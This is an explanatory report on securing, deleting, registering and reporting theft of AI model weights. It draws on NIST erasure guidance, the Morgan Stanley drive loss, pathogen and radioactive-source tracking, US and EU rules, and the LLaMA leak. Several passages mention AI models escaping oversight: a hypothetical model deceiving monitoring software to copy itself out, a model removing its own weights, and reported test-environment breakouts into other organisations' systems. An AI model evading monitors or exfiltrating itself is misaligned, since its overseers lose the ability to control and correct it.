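The US standards agency NIST published a draft of its revised guide to erasing storage in July 2025 and the final version in September. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, assume that an organisation already knows where its sensitive information is. Without that knowledge, they warn, it will probably lose control of some of the devices. They distinguish three levels of erasure:

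- To "clear" a device, its owner replaces the data in every location that ordinary commands can reach. This stops simple attempts at recovery.
- To "purge" it, the owner makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may be able to use the device again.
- To "destroy" it, the owner makes both recovery and reuse impossible.

Corrie can choose from four main techniques, each with a different weakness.

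| Technique | What Corrie does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Writes new data over the old | Misses hidden areas and does not work on broken drives |
| Built-in erase command | Instructs the drive to erase all its storage | Depends on the manufacturer having built the command properly |
| Cryptographic erasure | Destroys every copy of the encryption key | Fails if a key or an unencrypted file survives |
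| Physical destruction | Burns, melts or disintegrates the drive | Not possible for a customer of cloud storage |

Overwriting works better on older magnetic drives than on the flash drives in modern servers. A flash drive has spare capacity and moves data around to spread the wear, so ordinary commands cannot reach every place where the weights have been stored. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of storage, but the user can reach only 900 GB. The hidden 124 GB could hold about 6% of Heron. That fragment would be of little use for running the model, but the same space could easily hold a complete small model or an encryption key.

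Overwriting the data many times does not solve this problem. Some organisations used to make as many as 39 passes, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection. They also warn against relying on powerful magnets to erase flash drives. They advise against shredding for anything but the least sensitive data, since modern drives store data so densely that fragments may still be readable.

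Cryptographic erasure is faster, and for cloud storage it may be the only practical choice. If Corrie encrypted a copy with a 256-bit key and destroyed the key, a thief who could try 10^24 keys a second would need more than 10^45 years on average to find the right key. But Corrie has to destroy every copy of the key. Its key server probably has backups, and one of them could restore the key years after Corrie deleted the original.

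NIST (2025) notes that the final version of the guide clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable for this purpose. This matters to Corrie, which keeps its keys on its own server. The final version also refers readers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for the details of most other techniques.

For Stonebridge's 44 servers, Corrie could destroy the keys and then have Stonebridge run the built-in erase command on each drive. If one method failed, the other would probably protect the weights. Broken drives might not respond to the command, so Stonebridge would have to burn or melt them.

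### How Morgan Stanley lost its drives

Even a good deletion method is useless if nobody applies it. Morgan Stanley Smith Barney, the brokerage arm of the bank Morgan Stanley, closed two data centres in 2016 and hired a moving company to remove the equipment. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), from the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

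The moving company had no experience of destroying data. At first it used a specialist that wiped the drives and listed each one in a database, which Morgan Stanley could have checked at any time but never did. The moving company then switched to a second firm and sold it the equipment without asking it to wipe anything. In all, the moving company sold about 4,900 devices, some of which still contained customers' data.

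The second firm issued papers stating only that it had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of loss. The moving company forwarded them to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction, and again nobody read them. Morgan Stanley learned of the problem in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and could read the data. In 2021 it recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which together held at least 140,000 pieces of personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC published its order in 2022.

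Morgan Stanley also lost 42 devices from its local branches, which the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022) calls servers. The devices could encrypt data, but the firm didn't turn encryption on until 2018, and a software flaw then left older data unencrypted. Cryptographic erasure, which destroys the keys, would have left that older data readable. Corrie therefore needs to encrypt each drive before writing any weights to it.

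Another Morgan Stanley project shows why certificates need the right serial numbers. The moving company certified that it had destroyed 61 servers, but Morgan Stanley's rules required a list of the 244 hard drives inside them. The serial numbers on the list didn't match Morgan Stanley's records because each drive had more than one, and the two companies had written down different ones. The drives had already been destroyed, so Morgan Stanley had to ask the manufacturers which numbers belonged to the same drive. Photographs of the labels, taken before destruction, would have shown this.

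The SEC fined Morgan Stanley $35 million. Resource Recycling, a trade publication, reports that the Treasury Department had already fined the firm $60 million and that it paid another $68.2 million in a legal settlement. Those sums were a response to the loss of personal data. A developer that lost a drive containing only model weights might not face the same penalties, because the rules Morgan Stanley broke protect customers' information.

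### When a regulator orders deletion

Regulators can order a company to delete its models, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Everalbum and Rite Aid. If Anthropic received a similar order for a Claude model, it would have to break its promise to preserve the weights. A developer that makes such a promise should include an exception for legal orders, so that staff do not hide a copy because they think the promise requires it.

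A regulator also has to decide how to check that the company has obeyed. A sworn statement would make lying riskier but would not reveal a copy the company had forgotten. The regulator could learn more by comparing the company's register and logs with its suppliers' records and then inspecting the drives.

### Proving that a file still exists

It is much easier to prove that an archive still holds a model. An auditor can ask Corrie random questions about the contents of Heron's files. Corrie can answer reliably only if it still has the files, and the auditor can check the answers without having a copy.

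Suppose a file has four blocks. When Corrie archives it, Corrie hashes each block to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left:

a = H(h1, h2), b = H(h3, h4), root = H(a, b).

The auditor keeps only the root. A year later, the auditor asks for block 3, and Corrie sends it along with h4 and a. The auditor hashes the block to get h3, combines that with h4 to get b, and combines a with b. If the result matches the root, Corrie has supplied the original block.

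If Corrie divided Heron into one-kilobyte blocks, there would be two billion, and Corrie would need to send about 31 hashes with each one. A block and its hashes would still total only about two kilobytes. As with chips, a random sample of 300 blocks would probably reveal if 1% were missing. Checking 300 blocks a month for thirty years would disclose only about 0.005% of Heron.

A correct answer proves that Corrie can obtain the blocks, but it doesn't prove where Corrie keeps them or that the file is Heron. Corrie could have registered two terabytes of zeros and stored those instead. To rule this out, the auditor would have to compare the file with the running model before Corrie withdrew it from service.

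If the auditor's root comes from the encrypted files, Corrie could lose the key to the archive and still answer all of the auditor's questions correctly, even though nobody could run the model again. The auditor should therefore occasionally watch Corrie decrypt the archive and run Heron on a few test questions. That would also show that Corrie still has the software and settings the model needs.

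### Why no test can prove that every copy is gone

Suppose Corrie has destroyed every copy of Heron, while another company claims to have done so but keeps one on a disk in a safe. An auditor asks both companies for block 3, and both reply that they no longer have it. The dishonest company can match Corrie's answer to any other question, so the auditor can't tell the two apart by asking questions alone.

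An auditor can prove that a single disk no longer holds Heron. The auditor can disconnect a 10 TB disk from every other machine, fill it with 10 TB of random data and ask for randomly chosen blocks of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so a disk that returns every requested block has no room left for Heron. However, the auditor has to know the disk's true capacity, because a hidden area like the one in the draft's example could still contain part of the old file. The test also doesn't cover disks that the auditor never sees.

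The best available evidence for a whole company is the same combination of records and inspections that a regulator would use. Rewarding employees who report hidden copies might also help, since an engineer may know about a disk that appears in no record.

Given these limits, Corrie should certify in its own certificate that it destroyed 47 numbered copies, on drives it lists by serial number, and that it searched the systems it names on a stated date and found no other copies. It cannot support the claim that no copy of Heron exists outside the archive. If another copy turns up later, investigators can use the certificate to see which systems Corrie did not search.

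## Government registries and reports of missing copies

Corrie can show its deletion certificate to a buyer, an auditor or a court, but neither New York nor California requires it to send one to the state. A government can learn who holds a model's weights from regular filings and about missing copies from incident reports. The United States began collecting such filings in January 2024 and stopped within a year. New York, California and the EU have incident-reporting rules, but the states' rules cover a theft of weights only if someone gets hurt.

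### The federal reports on who held weights

In October 2023, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models that could pose a serious security risk. Companies had to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and how they protected them. The order went further than the state laws, which focus mainly on who trained a model, because it covered possession as well as ownership. Corrie would have named itself as Heron's owner and might have had to name Stonebridge as a possessor. The order did not define possession, so a host that stored the weights on encrypted disks but had no key might not have counted as a possessor.

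The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

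The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, its export-control bureau, BIS, proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model above the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send questions, including one about who owned and possessed the weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

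A sale of weights would not have triggered a filing. If Corrie had sold Heron on 20 April, Corrie's next filing date would have been 15 July, 86 days later, and its answers to BIS might not have arrived until mid-August. Even then, Corrie might not have had to mention the sale. The introduction to the proposal referred to "additions, updates, or changes" to earlier information, which would include a new owner, but the text of the rule would have required companies to notify BIS only about training runs and clusters. After seven quarters with neither, Corrie could have stopped filing even if the weights still existed. Fenwick would not have had to file unless it trained a large model or acquired a large cluster.

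BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the use of computing thresholds to decide who had to report.

Companies might also worry that such filings would expose their trade secrets. BIS would have kept the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publishing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

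President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final. He signed another order on advanced AI in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the new order aims to expand voluntary national security oversight of frontier models but does not require licences or advance approval. This makes the order a weak basis for a registry, because the holders a government most needs to find are less likely than others to volunteer.

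### How laboratories transfer dangerous pathogens

Pathogens resemble model weights more closely than uranium does, because a laboratory that sends a virus sample to another laboratory can keep some and grow more. Two US federal agencies oversee work with "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium.

Both laboratories complete parts of the same form before a shipment, and one of the agencies must approve it. The agency checks that the recipient is registered to hold that pathogen, and its approval lasts 30 days. The recipient returns the completed form within two business days of receiving the package, and it must notify the agency immediately if the package is damaged or more than 48 hours late. A laboratory that discovers a loss must report it immediately and send a fuller report within seven days, even if it has since found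 the material.

Between 2004 and 2010, the programme received 727 reports of possible theft, loss or release, and investigators confirmed that one specimen had disappeared in shipment. The total includes accidents such as spills, so it is not a count of missing samples. In 2013, a laboratory in Galveston, Texas, found only four of the five vials it expected of Guanarito virus, which causes a severe fever with bleeding. It reported the missing vial even though it thought staff had probably destroyed it during cleaning.

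The system could not detect material that nobody had listed. In July 2014, scientists clearing out a storeroom at a government research campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, although only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Siberia, were supposed to have any.

The same objection applies to a registry of weights, since it would not have revealed the forgotten backup that started Fenwick's dispute with Larkhill. But a registry makes a hidden copy easier to recognise once somebody finds it. The scientists in Maryland knew that the vials they found should not have been there, and they knew which agency to call. A technician who finds an unlabelled drive of weights today may not know whether it should be there or which agency to call.

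### How the US tracks radioactive sources

Since 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a national database of the most dangerous radioactive sources, such as those hospitals use to treat cancer. Each source has a serial number. When one changes hands, the sender and the recipient each file a report by the end of the next business day. If a hospital reports sending a source and nobody reports receiving it, the Commission can start asking questions within days.

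Every January, each licence holder compares its inventory with the database, resolves any differences and confirms the result. A company that discovers a mistake in an earlier report has five business days to correct it. If a dangerous source goes missing, the company must telephone the Commission immediately and send a written report within 30 days.

In an investigation published in 2016, the Government Accountability Office tested the licensing system for radioactive material by setting up three fictitious companies and applying for licences. One application succeeded, and the investigators altered that licence to persuade suppliers to sell them more than the original allowed. Each order was too small to appear in the national database, but together the orders would have been large enough to count as dangerous.

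A registry of weights could have both of these weaknesses. Corrie should therefore check a buyer's status with the registry rather than rely on a document from the buyer. The rules should also treat separate deliveries of parts of a model as one transfer if the recipient could assemble them.

### A transfer notice for weights

The pathogen system requires approval before a transfer, while the database of radioactive sources mostly records transfers afterwards. For weights, a regulator needs advance notice, because it cannot get the copies back if it learns of a bad sale even a day later. But requiring approval for every transfer would create a licensing system, which is a much bigger political step than a registry. A possible compromise is for both companies to notify the government ten business days before delivery. The government could then use whatever powers it already has to stop the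 transfer.

| Stage | Pathogens | Radioactive sources | Possible rule for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before transfer | Both laboratories complete a form; agency approves | Supplier checks the buyer's licence | Both companies file ten business days ahead |
| After arrival | Recipient files within two business days | Both parties file by the end of the next business day | Recipient confirms the file hashes by the end of the next business day |
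| Sender's remaining stock | Stays on its inventory | Falls by the amount sent | Sender lists deleted and kept copies within 30 days |
| Regular check | Inventory records and inspections | Comparison with the database every January | Every holder confirms its number of copies each January |

The third filing, on the sender's remaining copies, is the main addition. In Corrie's sale to Fenwick, the 49 original copies and the one made for delivery ended up as 45 with Fenwick, one with Corrie and four deleted. The registry can check that the filings agree:

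49 + 1 − 4 = 45 + 1.

If Corrie reported keeping no copies, the right-hand side would be 45 and the registry would know to ask about the missing copy. If Corrie and Fenwick both left out the same copy, their filings would still match, so having both parties file mainly catches mistakes and lies told by only one of them.

The notice should apply whenever another organisation gains the ability to read, copy or run the weights, regardless of who owns them. Such organisations would include a licensee that receives the files, an escrow agent that holds a key, or a cloud company that runs the model itself. New copies on servers that Corrie already rents would appear only in the January count, because otherwise Corrie would have to file every time it added a server. If 15 developers each made four transfers a year, the registry would receive 120 advance notices, which a small office could read.

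In an insolvency, the trustee would file on the developer's behalf. Ten business days' notice may be too long for a company that cannot pay its security staff, so the registry could allow shorter notice if the buyer were ready to take over protecting the weights immediately.

A list of every server with frontier weights would be an obvious target for thieves. The registry can reduce this risk by not storing addresses at all. Corrie would send the model's name, the holder's name, a contact, the number of copies and a short code:

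c = H(copy register, random number).

Corrie would keep the full register and the random number. If the regulator later needed the locations, Corrie would hand over both, and the regulator would recalculate c to check that Corrie had not altered the register since filing. Without the random number, a thief who knew the other entries and had narrowed the backup's location to 1,000 data centres could hash 1,000 versions of the register and see which one matched c.

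A stolen registry would still show which organisations had copies, and some of them, such as a small escrow firm, might be easier to steal from than Corrie. The government would therefore have to protect even this shorter list. The code would be useless if Corrie failed and lost the register or the random number, so Corrie should deposit encrypted copies of both with a third party.

The registry could also reveal a sale before the companies announced it. The rule could keep filings confidential, as BIS proposed in 2024, and limit publication to totals.

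Registry entries will also lose some value as open-weight models catch up, which recently took about four months. Each entry could therefore expire after a year unless the regulator found that the model still had a dangerous ability that public models lacked. An entry for a model that had several owners in its first year might still be useful later, because it would show a court who had the weights when they leaked.

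### When a developer must report stolen weights

A transfer notice covers only planned transfers. If someone steals Heron, the government depends on Corrie to report it, and New York lawmakers sharply narrowed the duty to report theft before it took effect.

The RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, gave developers 72 hours to tell New York's homeland security division about the theft, accidental release or "escape" of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, among other incidents. A theft had to be reported only if it provided demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, which the Act defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The theft of a usable copy of a dangerous model would probably have met that test, but the theft of an encrypted drive without its key might not have.

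The amendments, as they appear in the New York State Assembly's bill, replaced this list with a narrower definition of a "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or removal, now counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that relied on early guidance could easily miss this change. For example, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), written to reflect the agreed amendments before they passed, still listed theft of weights as reportable within 72 hours.

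California's SB 53 has the same definition as the amended New York law. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is broader because its ninth commitment covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of weights by a thief or by the model itself, even if nobody is hurt.

| Rules | Is theft reportable if nobody is hurt? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | Yes, if it shows a greater risk of critical harm | 72 hours | State homeland security division |
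| RAISE Act as amended | Usually not | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Department of Financial Services office; a suitable authority in an emergency |
| California, SB 53 | Usually not | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in an emergency |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the breach is serious | 5 days for a first report | AI Office |

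Suppose a thief copies Heron, Corrie finds out on 3 June, and a criminal uses the copy in November in an attack that injures someone. Corrie would have had to report the theft by 6 June under the original RAISE Act and, if it had signed the EU Code, by 8 June under the Code. Under the amended Act, it would have 72 hours from learning of the injury in November, so the thief would have had five months to make more copies before a report was due.

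The amended definition is also stricter about AI models than about human thieves. A separate part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured. Corrie would probably have to report it if Heron tricked Corrie's monitoring software and copied itself out, but would not have to if an engineer did the same thing with Heron's files.

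Legislators could have exempted failed break-ins and thefts of unreadable files from reporting without making injury a condition. Some limit is reasonable because a large developer may detect many failed break-ins, and reports on all of them could bury the serious ones.

None of the four sets of rules clearly covers a copy that has gone missing. If Corrie's register lists 43 copies on its servers and a scan finds 42, Corrie has no evidence of theft and probably doesn't have to report anything. The Galveston laboratory had to report its missing vial in almost the same situation. A rule for weights could require a report if the developer has not explained the difference within seven days, or immediately if the missing copy was unencrypted or its key might be with it. The seven-day period would avoid reports when, for example, a server was offline during the scan.

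Reports that do reach New York will not help a prospective buyer much, because they are exempt from the state's public records law and the office's annual reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Fenwick would have to ask Corrie whether anyone had ever stolen Heron. The office will also accept reports from the public, so a former engineer who knew about a stolen copy could report it even if Corrie did not.

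### What recall could achieve after the LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and agreed to use them only for research. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the anonymous forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta asked websites such as GitHub to remove copies and download tools, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded to their computers.

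The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they took up 130 GB, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about 17 minutes. A reporting deadline of 72 hours, or even one hour, would have been far too late to stop the weights from spreading.

Recall is more likely to work when few people have the copy and investigators know where to look. If Corrie discovers that a recycler has sold one of its drives, or that a former employee has put Heron in a private cloud folder, the police or the cloud company may recover the files before anyone shares them. Developers should call for help in the first few hours, when they know least about how far a copy has spread.

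A quick report is still useful after a public leak. Other companies can prepare for the attacks that the model makes easier, and the developer can change its keys and protect its remaining copies. Investigators can also save download logs before the sites delete them. In Meta's case, a registry would have given investigators a list of everyone the company had sent the weights to, but it would not have identified the leaker, because all the recipients had the same files.

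LLaMA would have been too small for the current rules in New York and California. A common estimate of the computing power used in training is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. The largest model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations,

or about one-180th of the 10^26 threshold. In July 2023, Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. For a model like LLaMA, a registry entry would have been useful for less than five months.

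### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission sent the requests after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

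The Commission asked developers how they protect their models and the buildings that house them. It wanted to know how they stop people or AI systems "from stealing the model", as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, put it in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked how developers monitor models after release and how much access they give outside evaluators.

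The safety requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to a larger group. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine. Fines for breaking the Act's rules can be up to 3% of annual turnover.

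In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A shorter reporting deadline would not help with this, because a developer can report only what it finds in its logs. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, said that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027.

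The public accounts of these requests do not mention copy registers, but the Commission could probably ask for one. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents it needs to check compliance, and the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect those models adequately. Companies that signed the Code have already agreed to keep a register or an equivalent record. The Commission could therefore find out where a signatory stores its weights without building a central database that thieves could attack. But it would have to know which company to ask, and after an unreported sale it might ask the seller instead of the buyer.
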